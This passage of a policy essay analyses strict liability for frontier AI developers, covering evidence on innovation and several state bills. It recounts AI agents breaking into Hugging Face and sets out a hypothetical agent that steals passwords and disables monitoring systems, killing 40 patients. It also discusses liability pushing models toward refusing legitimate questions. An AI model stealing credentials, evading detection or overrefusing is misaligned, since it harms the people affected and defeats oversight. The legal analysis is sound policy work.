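Liability would still affect some individual answers. Suppose answering a virology question has a one-in-10-billion chance of helping someone cause a $10 billion epidemic. The expected harm is $1, which is probably far more than the developer earns by answering. Even a developer that could pay only $5 billion would expect to lose 50 cents. Either developer would have good reason to refuse, although nearly everyone who asks is a student, a doctor or a vaccine researcher.

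Even without strict liability, developers restrict answers that people could use to cause harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer questions on some topics because of the risk of misuse. Strict liability would make developers more restrictive, but it would also give them a reason to find out who is asking. OpenAI, for example, lets people who verify their identity use its models for riskier cybersecurity work.

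A developer can also limit who gets a model first. Suppose that releasing a model that finds security flaws to everyone would prevent $30 billion of damage, cause $10 billion and earn its developer $5 billion. A strictly liable developer would lose $5 billion, so it would hold the model back, and society would lose a net gain of $20 billion. But suppose the developer could release it only to banks, power companies and the makers of operating systems, and that this would prevent $24 billion of damage, cause $2 billion and earn the developer $4 billion. The developer would make $2 billion after paying damages, and society would gain $22 billion, more than from a general release.

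With those figures, strict liability leads to the better decision. It leads to a worse one if the people who most need the model, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, are not on any list of trusted customers. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes therefore removes most of the objection, but the objection still holds for dangerous knowledge that many people unknown to the developer have good reasons to want.

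### Research spending and medical implants

No one can yet measure how strict liability would affect frontier AI, but economists have studied how lawsuits affect innovation in other industries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) estimated that, among large American manufacturers, liability increased research spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs but reduced research at very high levels. A company that fears lawsuits can try to invent a safer product or leave the market, and leaving becomes more attractive as lawsuits get more expensive.

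Viscusi (2012) acknowledges in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that the data compare companies with one another, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. He also reports that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs, so research may have partly led to lawsuits rather than the reverse. He thinks courts are biased against unfamiliar risks and that huge, unpredictable punitive awards give companies poor guidance. Frontier AI is unfamiliar, and the awards Weil proposes could be enormous, so frontier developers might well be in the range where liability reduces research.

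The clearest evidence that liability can suppress useful products comes from medical implants. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold plastics and silicone to implant makers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and many patients sued its supplier DuPont, which had much more money. Many other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because they feared similar lawsuits.

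Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing confidence in implants. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not weigh this against any gain in safety.

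Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. According to the Domestic Policy Council's *Statement of the President* (1998), a draft prepared for the law's signing, no court had found these suppliers liable. They feared that defending themselves would cost far more than they earned from implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years after the law passed.

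A frontier developer could be in DuPont's position, because it sells one general-purpose model to many industries and some of its customers are start-ups that could not pay for a serious accident. Galasso and Luo mention that the same thing might happen in AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistakes, it might refuse to supply it.

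The comparison gives less reason to worry about a rule limited to catastrophes. DuPont sold an ordinary material that became harmful in another company's product, while the proposed rule covers models whose own capabilities are dangerous. A legislature could also protect developers from liability for customers' mistakes, as Congress protected DuPont. But the suppliers stopped selling because of the cost of lawsuits they expected to win, and a frontier developer might stop selling too if the law left it unclear which accidents counted as catastrophes.

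Later research found less lasting damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a study of 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. The study covered 37 large groups of lawsuits, with more than 215,000 cases in total. While the lawsuits continued, typically for about seven years, companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the categories under dispute. Product introductions then recovered. The companies did not patent less or introduce fewer products in other categories. The products they introduced afterward had fewer and less severe reported problems.

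That is encouraging, but seven years is a long time in AI. A device company can also stop developing hip implants and carry on with pacemakers, whereas a frontier developer uses much the same model for medicine, programming and education, so a lawsuit over one use could affect the others.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

The objection applies especially well to vaccines, because vaccinating a child also protects other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing. Parents' lawsuits against the makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

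Congress created a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986. A tax on each dose funds the payments, families do not have to prove fault, and the scheme largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who writes that this protection revived the market and that research flourished. Galasso and Luo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies to increase the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. The 1986 scheme was one of the three, but the other two increased demand without changing liability, so the result does not show how much of the increase in trials came from protection from lawsuits.

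This history is good evidence that liability can drive manufacturers away from a product worth far more than they earn from it. But part of the trouble came from doubtful claims about causation, since later research found little support for the belief that the whooping cough vaccine caused permanent brain damage. Regulators also test vaccines before anyone can sell them, and know roughly how often vaccines cause injuries. So Congress could protect manufacturers from liability without giving up its main means of keeping vaccines safe. If it protected AI developers the same way today, it would have no comparable system of approval to rely on.

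Light aircraft are a less certain example. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small planes and other general aviation aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna went back to making them. By 2000, annual shipments had risen to about 2,800.

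Even after this substantial recovery, output was less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used planes had also reduced demand. Manufacturers were particularly exposed to liability because their planes stayed in use for decades. An AI developer can avoid such a long period of liability by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them and is in much the same position as Cessna.

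This research shows what happens when companies fear lawsuits, which they already do under negligence. It doesn't test the change Weil wants, from negligence to strict liability. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) calls worries about innovation overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still want to invest after paying for the risks. This seems right about investment as a whole. Ramakrishnan cites a report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, and moderate damages would not stop them. But liability could still lead companies that keep building models to train them to refuse too many questions.

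### Small companies and conflicting state laws

*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that special liability rules for AI would discourage people from using it and favor rich organizations over start-ups and nonprofits. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (Frazier, 2025) makes a related argument about state laws. By June 2025, American lawmakers, mostly in the states, were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. Companies offer the same AI products nationwide, but Frazier expects vague standards such as "reasonable protections" to mean different things in different places. Large companies can hire lawyers to track the differences, but small ones may not be able to. He also doubts that judges and state officials know enough about AI, and thinks companies might produce paperwork instead of making their models safer. He wants Congress to set one national policy.

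Weil replies to Frazier that strict liability avoids most of these problems. Strict liability sets no safety rules, so a company would not have to follow different ones in each state. The company has the same reason everywhere to make its model safe enough to be worth the damages it might owe. Weil agrees that governments have limited expertise, but thinks this is a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because liability leaves developers to work out the precautions.

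This is a good answer about safety rules, but Weil goes too far in writing that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem "entirely". States could still disagree about which harms were covered, how to prove causation, whether one company must pay another's share, and how large a punitive award could be. A developer that sells the same model everywhere would have to prepare for the state with the harshest rules. But companies that sell cars and medicines already deal with such differences, so this is more an argument for a uniform rule than against strict liability. Weil also sees some advantages in a federal rule.

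A liability rule for frontier developers would leave out most start-ups, because bills usually identify those developers by computing power or cost. For the start-ups it did cover, strict liability alone could be too lenient. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected payment is $2 billion for a company that can pay in full, but only $1 million for a start-up with $100 million, because the start-up can't lose more than it has.

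Compulsory insurance would reverse that advantage. If the start-up had to buy $10 billion of coverage, its premium would have to be at least $100 million to cover the insurer's expected payment, and that would take all of the start-up's assets. The requirement would probably keep it from releasing the model. This is hard on the start-up, but being small doesn't seem to justify taking a $2 billion risk with other people's lives.

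Start-ups that build on frontier models have more to fear, as the implant makers did. A supplier could cut off their access if it decided that their business was too risky, even if no law applied to the start-ups directly.

### Developers that publish their weights

The argument that developers aren't paid for all the benefits they create is strongest for models that anyone can download, because most of the benefit goes to other people when a developer gives the weights away. Ramakrishnan lists independent safety research, better privacy protection, and less power for a few large companies among these benefits. Published models can also help people defend their computers. He cites the US government's cybersecurity agency, which wrote in 2024 that most security experts think publishing security tools does more good than harm. He cautions that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers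 or defenders more.

A developer that expected to pay for every attack involving its published weights would have a strong reason to keep them private. But such attacks are hard to trace, which reduces the damages the developer can expect to pay. One company might therefore withhold a fairly safe model because it overestimated its liability, while another might publish a dangerous one because it expected nobody to trace the harm.

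Weil thinks tort law cannot address some harms from publishing model weights. He imagines that Meta publishes a model and Chinese companies learn enough from it to come closer to the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that injury. Weil concludes that published models may need some direct regulation, even though he wants liability to be the main way of governing AI.

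### Reasons not to look for danger

Liability can also discourage a company from learning how dangerous its products are. A record of thorough testing may help persuade a jury that the company was careful. But the same record can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew about the danger, which could justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic chemicals have long had this reason not to investigate. He is especially worried about AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies that would be sued.

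Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents the opposite view, that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for risks before release, though the two views can both be true. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, which would cause $500 million of harm. A test would reveal the flaw, and the developer could then spend $50 million to prevent half the harm. This example leaves out the cost of the test and assumes that the developer is strictly liable and would still release the model.

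If victims could always prove causation, the developer would expect to pay $50 million without the test and $30 million with it, so it would run the test. Now suppose that victims could prove causation only 20% of the time without the developer's test results but 80% with them, and that a jury might double the damages because the developer had known about the flaw.

| Situation | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test |
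|---|---|---|
| Victims can always prove causation | $50 million | $30 million |
| Same, with punitive damages for a known flaw | $50 million | $55 million |
| Test results make causation easier to prove | $10 million | $25 million |
| Same, with punitive damages for a known flaw | $10 million | $45 million |

The test would save society $20 million in every row, but the developer would run it only in the first.

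Strict liability removes one reason for developers to avoid learning about their models' dangers, because victims no longer need evidence that the developer was careless, but other reasons remain. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad behavior would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish punitive damages, but companies that escape some lawsuits would then have too little reason to be careful. Evidence about causation also becomes more valuable to victims when they do not have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, a developer that ran a safety test and reduced the danger might convince a jury that it had been careful and pay nothing, though a jury might also think it reckless to release a model with a known flaw.

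Weil's form of punitive damages would give developers less reason to avoid testing for risks. The damages depend partly on what the developer should have known, so a company could not lower the award merely by skipping an obvious test. But the jury would have to work out what the skipped test would have shown, and the results of any tests the developer did run would still be the plaintiffs' best evidence of a high risk.

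Research on medical devices provides some evidence that disclosure attracts lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept many reports of problems with about 100 kinds of device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo (2024) used both the hidden and the public reports, and found that publishing such information significantly affected how likely lawsuits were.

AI companies nevertheless disclosed several embarrassing failures in 2026. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that the Hugging Face breach in July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions nobody had noticed, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August. On August 26, OpenAI published a detailed account of the breach, and outside investigators reported that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

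Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against Ramakrishnan's worry, because the company searched for the incidents itself and could probably have kept them private. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach and contacted the FBI. The harm in these cases was also fairly small, and a company that discovered its model might have contributed to hundreds of deaths would have much more to lose by disclosing it.

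### Requiring tests before release

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to make it more expensive for companies to remain ignorant of risks. A company that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and reported it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring those experts. A company could also owe more if it had skipped a safety measure that a similar developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

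*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses rewarding companies with protection from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Companies would then have less reason to hide what they knew. But if the audits missed a danger, the victims might have nobody to sue.

Ramakrishnan does not think changes to liability can solve the whole problem. Extra damages for failing to investigate do little to deter a company that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway. A company already facing a ruinous judgment might even take more risks. If it has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion, it has nothing more to lose by rushing out a dangerous model that might earn enough to save it.

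He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, and to give government officials or independent experts the power to check. In September 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now says they are emerging.

Weil argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would inhibit innovation at least as much as liability would. Regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too weak. A company also has little reason to do more than the rules require. He cites nuclear power in the United States as a warning, because stricter regulation after 1974 almost entirely stifled it.

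Those are good reasons not to let officials dictate how to build a model, but weaker reasons to oppose requiring developers to test for specified dangers, let outsiders check the results and report serious incidents. Officials can require a company to test whether its model helps novices make biological weapons even if the officials don't know how to prevent it. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The two can complement each other, since a developer that is required to test for a danger can't avoid damages by choosing not to learn about it, and the test results would help victims prove causation and insurers set premiums.

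## State bills that would impose strict liability

A legislature can impose strict liability by statute, without waiting for a judge to decide whether frontier AI meets the common-law test for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Weil argues for legislating quickly because courts cannot announce a rule until a case reaches them, which means developers may make their riskiest decisions before they know the rule.

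Legislators in New York and Rhode Island have introduced bills that would make developers pay for some accidents however careful they were. Vermont's H.792 covers similar ground but would still require victims to prove carelessness. None of these bills had left committee at its last recorded action. The Future of Life Institute has also written a model bill, the ARCH Act, that any state could adopt and that applies only to catastrophes. (A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.)

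### Judging a model as if it were a person

Weil helped write the New York and Rhode Island bills. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, refers to Weil's "hands on work crafting" them. The Rhode Island bill came first, in early 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York bill that June.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or A8833, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The company that first trained such a model would be strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using it, on two conditions. First, the model must have caused the injury by doing something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult did it. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated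 it. The bill excludes defamation.

The nearest existing rule makes employers pay for torts their employees commit at work. A trucking company that trained and supervised a driver perfectly still has to pay if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist, but it owes nothing if the driver was also careful. A8833 would put the developer in the same position. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that courts could not easily apply the employer rule to AI systems, because they are not legal persons and cannot commit torts. The bill avoids this problem by comparing the model's conduct with a person's.

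Some torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, the court would presume that the model had the necessary state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer could present evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems have no mental states.

A developer could defend itself by proving that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. It could instead prove that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than its user expected but a person who did the same thing would not have been at fault. If a hospital's model misses a tumor that a careful radiologist would also have missed, the patient has no claim under the bill. Both defenses largely repeat what the plaintiff already has to prove, because conduct that meets the human standard isn't negligent,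 so the bill leaves it unclear who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

So A8833 is strict about the developer's conduct but not the model's. This addresses much of Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would suppress useful answers, because a developer would not have to pay for every plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

The bill also does not cover deliberate misuse. Weil explains why in his *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), which supported the similar Rhode Island bill. Users who intended the harm, or could have anticipated it, are probably liable already, and he wanted to protect outsiders from accidents that users could not foresee. But A8833 would not help the families in the pathogen example, because the man who used the models meant to start an epidemic.

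The condition about what a user could have anticipated may cause problems even in accidents, because developers would be strictly liable less often as a danger became better known. For example, as people learn that AI agents sometimes break into other computers, a developer can more plausibly argue that its customer should have expected a break-in. The bill also does not explain what happens when the developer is the user, as OpenAI was when its models broke into Hugging Face. Read literally, the bill would let OpenAI avoid strict liability by showing that it should have anticipated the breach. OpenAI would be unlikely to argue this, because it would help a plaintiff prove negligence.

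A8833 has no special rule on damages, so plaintiffs would get ordinary compensation, and punitive damages would still require bad conduct, as they usually do. According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), the Assembly sent the bill back to its Science and Technology Committee on January 7, 2026. New York's two-year session ends at the end of 2026, and the bill will lapse unless it passes by then.

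### Rhode Island's two attempts

Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored S 358 and its House companion, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025). The bill has the same conditions and defenses as A8833, but it also covers companies that modify someone else's model. A company would count as a developer if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Copies that received less than $1 million of fine-tuning would also be covered. A copy that received $5 million of fine-tuning seems to fall into neither category, probably because of a drafting mistake.

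In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu described S 358 as narrowly focused on accidental harms. BillTrack50 records that a Senate committee held the bill for further study in March 2025. The bill died when that year's session ended.

Carson and three colleagues tried again with a much broader bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). It has no threshold for computing power or cost, so it would cover a student who fine-tunes a small model. It would also let users sue, not just outsiders. The bill drops the word "strictly" but would still impose strict liability, because developers would be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised".

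H 8052 improves on the earlier condition about users. A developer would avoid liability if the conduct resulted from the user's negligence, but not merely because the user could have anticipated it. If a hospital knew that an AI agent carried a small risk and reasonably used it anyway, that would not relieve the developer of liability.

The change to the defenses matters more. In the earlier bills, the defenses protect a developer only from strict liability, but H 8052 makes them "absolute", so they also defeat claims under existing law. Suppose a model drives as well as a careful person but still kills 100 people a year, and a $50 million improvement would prevent half of those deaths. At $10 million per life, the improvement is worth $500 million. Today, a victim's family could argue that leaving it out was negligent or made the design defective. Although H 8052 is meant to help victims,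 it would let the developer defeat both claims by proving that its model drove as well as a careful human.

The defenses may also turn out to protect nobody. They apply to a "covered model" or a derivative of one, but H 8052 copied these terms from the earlier bill without their definitions, so a court would have to decide what they mean.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed the bill in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, *HB 8052* (2026). Its strongest objection is that a developer that published a model for anyone to download could be strictly liable for an accident in a product it had never heard of. Without a cost threshold, this would affect hobbyists as well as large companies.

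Other parts of the letter are less convincing. TechNet argues that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, but a strictly liable company still saves money by preventing accidents, as Shavell's blasting company did when it built the barrier. TechNet also objects that it is very hard to trace an injury to a particular decision during development. That is true, but victims would have to trace the injury to a careless decision under the negligence rule TechNet prefers, while H 8052 would require them to trace it only to the model's conduct.

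TechNet has a stronger objection, that the human standard of care is hard to define for a general-purpose model. A court could usually look at the job the model was doing when it caused the injury and ask how a careful person would have done it. That comparison is harder for work no person does, such as searching a million computers for security flaws in an hour.

The committee held H 8052 for further study on March 26, 2026, the last action that BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists.

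### Vermont's bill is closer to negligence

Vermont's *H.792* (2026), from Representative Monique Priestley and 17 colleagues, would not make AI developers strictly liable, although it begins by declaring that AI systems can be "inherently dangerous". A developer would owe damages "only if" the plaintiff proved that it failed to take reasonable care over the product's design, its warnings or a promise about its safety.

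To prove a design defect, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical alternative design would have reduced it without making the product much less useful. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviors as part of a design, and the alternative could be a different way of training, testing or releasing the model. That would help with Weil's complaint that victims can rarely name a precaution the developer left out, because they could argue for a more limited release. But plaintiffs would still lose if nobody could have known of the danger.

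The bill also requires the plaintiff to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses of its system. This seems to be an error, and the drafters presumably meant that the developer failed to account for them.

H.792 sets no threshold for computing power and covers any generative AI system, as well as other systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. It allows claims for financial and emotional harm as well as physical injury. The company using a system would be liable only if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it contrary to the developer's promises. A court would reduce the award if the plaintiff had been careless.

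Developers that test their systems, reduce foreseeable risks and publish certain information would get a safe harbor, under which courts would presume that their products were not defective unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would give developers some reason to look for dangers, but the test results they would have to publish could help plaintiffs.

The bill therefore gives victims little beyond ordinary negligence law, except that it settles that AI is a product. Treating AI as a product would bring them only slightly closer to strict liability. Weil told Rhode Island's lawmakers in his testimony that manufacturing defects, the only category of product defect with truly strict liability, are rare in software because every copy is nearly identical. H.792 does, however, leave victims' existing claims intact, unlike H 8052.

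H.792 resembles a framework that the Center for Humane Technology recommends in *Policy in Action*. The framework would treat AI as a product and give some protection to developers that meet risk management standards. The Center says it promotes the framework to policymakers across the country, but it is not clear who drafted H.792. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the bill went to a House committee on January 28, 2026 and advanced no further. It presumably lapsed when the two-year session ended.

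### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) comes closest to what Weil wants courts to do. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, which would end the arguments about common usage and sellers. Alex Tsalidis wrote the act, and the Future of Life Institute published it on July 24, 2026.

A frontier developer would be strictly liable only if its model caused catastrophic harm, which the Act defines as any of the following:

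- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

(Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, has similar thresholds but would limit liability, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports.)

Victims would not have to show that the developer was careless, that the model was defective, or that the model did something a person could be sued for. The developer could not escape liability by showing that the model acted by itself or contrary to its design. Unlike the New York and Rhode Island bills, the Act has no exception for deliberate misuse, so it would cover the 300 deaths in the pathogen example. The victims' families would still face the same disputes over causation, including whether the perpetrator's crime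 broke the chain of causation, because the Act leaves causation to ordinary law.

A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and has a model that can do several kinds of intellectual work and could cause a catastrophe. The 10²⁶ figure is in brackets in the text, so each state can choose its own. A fixed number will exclude companies that learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

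### Who would pay under the ARCH Act

The Act would make all the frontier developers that worked on a model jointly and severally liable. They might include one company that trained the base model and another that improved its programming ability.

Only frontier developers would be liable under the Act. Hospitals that use a model, start-ups that build products on it, cloud companies and universities would all be exempt, though victims could still sue them under other law. The Future of Life Institute argues that small companies can do little to test or fix the underlying model, yet developers use contracts to make them bear the cost when it fails. The Act would therefore void contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

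This puts the cost on the company best able to make the model safer, but it also gives developers more reason to stop supplying start-ups, as DuPont and other suppliers did with implant makers. If a start-up adapted a model badly and 100 people died, the developer would owe the full damages and could not recover them through its contract with the start-up.

The ban on these contracts has a more serious flaw. It covers any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer against liability under the Act, which is exactly what a liability insurance policy does. The rest of the Act makes clear that the drafters had downstream companies in mind, and a judge might well interpret the ban that way. But an insurer would hesitate to sell billions of dollars of coverage under a contract that a court might void. A state that adopted the Act should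 add an exception for insurance.

Under the Act, a developer that published its model's weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, but only for five years after release. The foreseeability requirement and five-year limit don't apply to a model that stays on the developer's own servers, which gives developers another reason to publish. Five years might also be too short, since a criminal could still be using the model after that.

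Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and a contract could not require them to arbitrate instead. The state's attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the model disrupted critical infrastructure.

### Harms below the thresholds and harms too large to pay for

The Act does not provide punitive damages for risks that did not lead to harm, and it does not require insurance. Its findings describe harms that no victim or downstream company could "absorb or insure against", but it does not address harms that the developer could not pay for either.

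At $10 million per life, a company with $1 trillion could pay for at most 100,000 deaths. The Act would give that company a reason to prevent accidents that kill between 100 and 100,000 people, but the company would pay no more for killing a billion. For Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion, the range is only 100 to 500 deaths. Requiring that developer to also carry $10 billion of insurance would raise the upper limit to 1,500.

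Weil would charge developers for larger catastrophes after a near miss, but most near misses, including the drug trial he describes and the breach of Hugging Face, would fall below the Act's thresholds. The developer Ramakrishnan describes would therefore choose the same basic safety regime as under ordinary strict liability.

Critical infrastructure is the main exception. If a model shut down a state's power grid for an hour and did little damage, the incident might still meet the threshold, and the attorney general could ask for a penalty based on how much worse the failure could have been. This makes the unlimited penalty the closest thing in the Act to Weil's punitive damages. But the Act gives no method for setting the penalty, and because the state would receive the money, the constitutional ban on excessive fines would apply.

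The thresholds also create odd incentives. Suppose an accident would kill 120 people, and a precaution would reduce that to 90. The precaution would prevent $300 million of harm but save a careful developer $1.2 billion, because the developer would owe nothing under the Act for 90 deaths. For the same reason, strict liability would give the developer no incentive to prevent any of the remaining 90 deaths.

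Deaths and injuries count toward the thresholds if they result from a single event or from all of one developer's models over 12 months. This could include harm that hardly looks catastrophic. In the earlier example, one in 20 million answers about medicine doses contributed to a fatal overdose. A chatbot that gave two billion answers about doses in a year would contribute to 100 deaths, so its developer could be strictly liable for ordinary medical advice. Much of Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious answers would then apply to the Act after all, at least for the most popular models.

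Victims would find that route difficult. A woman whose husband died of an overdose would have to prove that the developer's models caused his death and at least 99 others within a year. Plaintiffs could share the cost of proving this in a class action, but a lawyer might not want to start one before knowing whether there were enough deaths.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the ARCH Act, would cover smaller accidents. It has no casualty threshold, and it would classify frontier models as products even when companies provide them as a service. Victims would have to prove that the model was defective. Courts would consider how well the developer tested the model, whether it had reasonable security, and whether a person could have stopped the model in time. Those questions are mostly about reasonable care, so the bill is closer to negligence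 than to strict liability. However, following the best practice of the day would not by itself protect a developer.

Some features of the companion bill would also improve the ARCH Act. Developers would have to keep test results and records of their models' behavior for at least six years. If they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have supported a finding that the model was defective, but not that it caused the harm. The ban on shifting costs applies only to contracts with companies that help to develop, distribute or use the model, so it does not threaten insurance. But compensation for a near miss would still not reflect the larger catastrophe it could have become.

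### Forty deaths in two states

Suppose a medical billing company tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of disputed claims. The agent steals passwords to look up records in hospital networks, then disables the systems that might expose it. Hospitals in two states lose access to patient records and to the equipment that dispenses drugs. Forty people die, a loss valued at $400 million, and fewer than 500 are seriously injured. The hospitals lose another $600 million to repairs, recovery work and cancelled operations. The agent's developer used far more than 10²⁶ computing operations and spent far more than $100 million to train its model, and it took every precaution known at the time. Assume both states have passed whichever bill is under discussion.

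Under A8833, the families have a strong claim. The patients were not using the agent, and a person who stole passwords and disabled hospital computers would be committing a crime. No careful billing clerk would have done it, so neither defense works. The families have to prove that the agent's actions caused each death, and some of the patients were already very ill. They probably also have to show that the billing company could not reasonably have anticipated the break-in, and the developer would answer that everyone has known about such behavior since the summer of 2026. Rhode Island's 2025 bill leads to the same result.

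The hospitals are less certain to recover their $600 million. A8833 covers only the kinds of harm that count in a negligence case, and courts often refuse to compensate lost income unless it follows from an injury or damage to property. The developer might therefore owe from $400 million to $1 billion, not counting the claims of people who were injured.

H 8052 would help the families more, because they would need to show only that the billing company was not negligent. Its reference to "all injuries" might also help the hospitals recover their lost income.

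In Vermont, the families would probably lose. They would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and had a practical way to reduce it. In this example, the developer had already done everything anyone knew how to do. The families would do a little better under the Future of Life Institute's products bill, because they could argue that the model was defective if no human had a realistic chance of stopping it. They could also sue the billing company under that bill if its own actions were a proximate cause of the deaths.

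The ARCH Act might not apply, even though it seems meant for cases like an AI agent shutting down hospitals. Forty deaths and $600 million are both below its thresholds, so the families would have to show that the agent significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Act adopts a federal definition of that term, which covers systems vital to the whole country, and adds anything whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the state's own public health or safety. Hospitals that treat half the people in a small state would probably qualify, but three of the 200 hospitals in a large state might not, so families in the two states could get different results from the same accident.

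They have two other ways to bring the case under the Act. If the developer's models had caused 60 other deaths within the same 12 months, the total would reach 100. The families whose own state did not qualify could also try suing in the other state, since the Act applies wherever the model was available. The developer would object that a state should not govern deaths that happened elsewhere.

Small changes to the facts would affect liability differently across the bills. If the hospitals had been using the agent themselves, A8833 and Rhode Island's 2025 bill would exclude their losses but not the patients' deaths. If a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospitals, those two bills and H 8052 would not apply. The ARCH Act would still apply, though a defendant could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. If the agent had merely installed a faulty update that a careful technician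 might also have installed, the developer would have a good defense in New York and Rhode Island.

None of the bills would make the developer pay for harm that could have happened but didn't. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent would spread to hospitals across the country and kill 200,000 people, a loss of $2 trillion. Weil would add the expected harm, $2 billion, to the award. That is twice the $1 billion of losses in the two states, which is within the usual constitutional ratio. The Supreme Court's objection to punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit would still apply.

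| Bill | Strict? | Careful developer liable for the 40 deaths? | What the families must prove, besides causation | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York A8833 | Yes, if the model's conduct would be a tort or crime in a person | Probably | The user could not reasonably have anticipated the conduct | In committee, January 2026 |
| Rhode Island S 358 / H 5224 | Same as New York | Probably | Same as New York | Died in 2025 |
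| Rhode Island H 8052 | Same, but with absolute defenses | Probably | The user was not negligent | Held for study, March 2026 |
| Vermont H.792 | No | Probably not | Lack of reasonable care and, for a design claim, a practical alternative | In committee, January 2026 |
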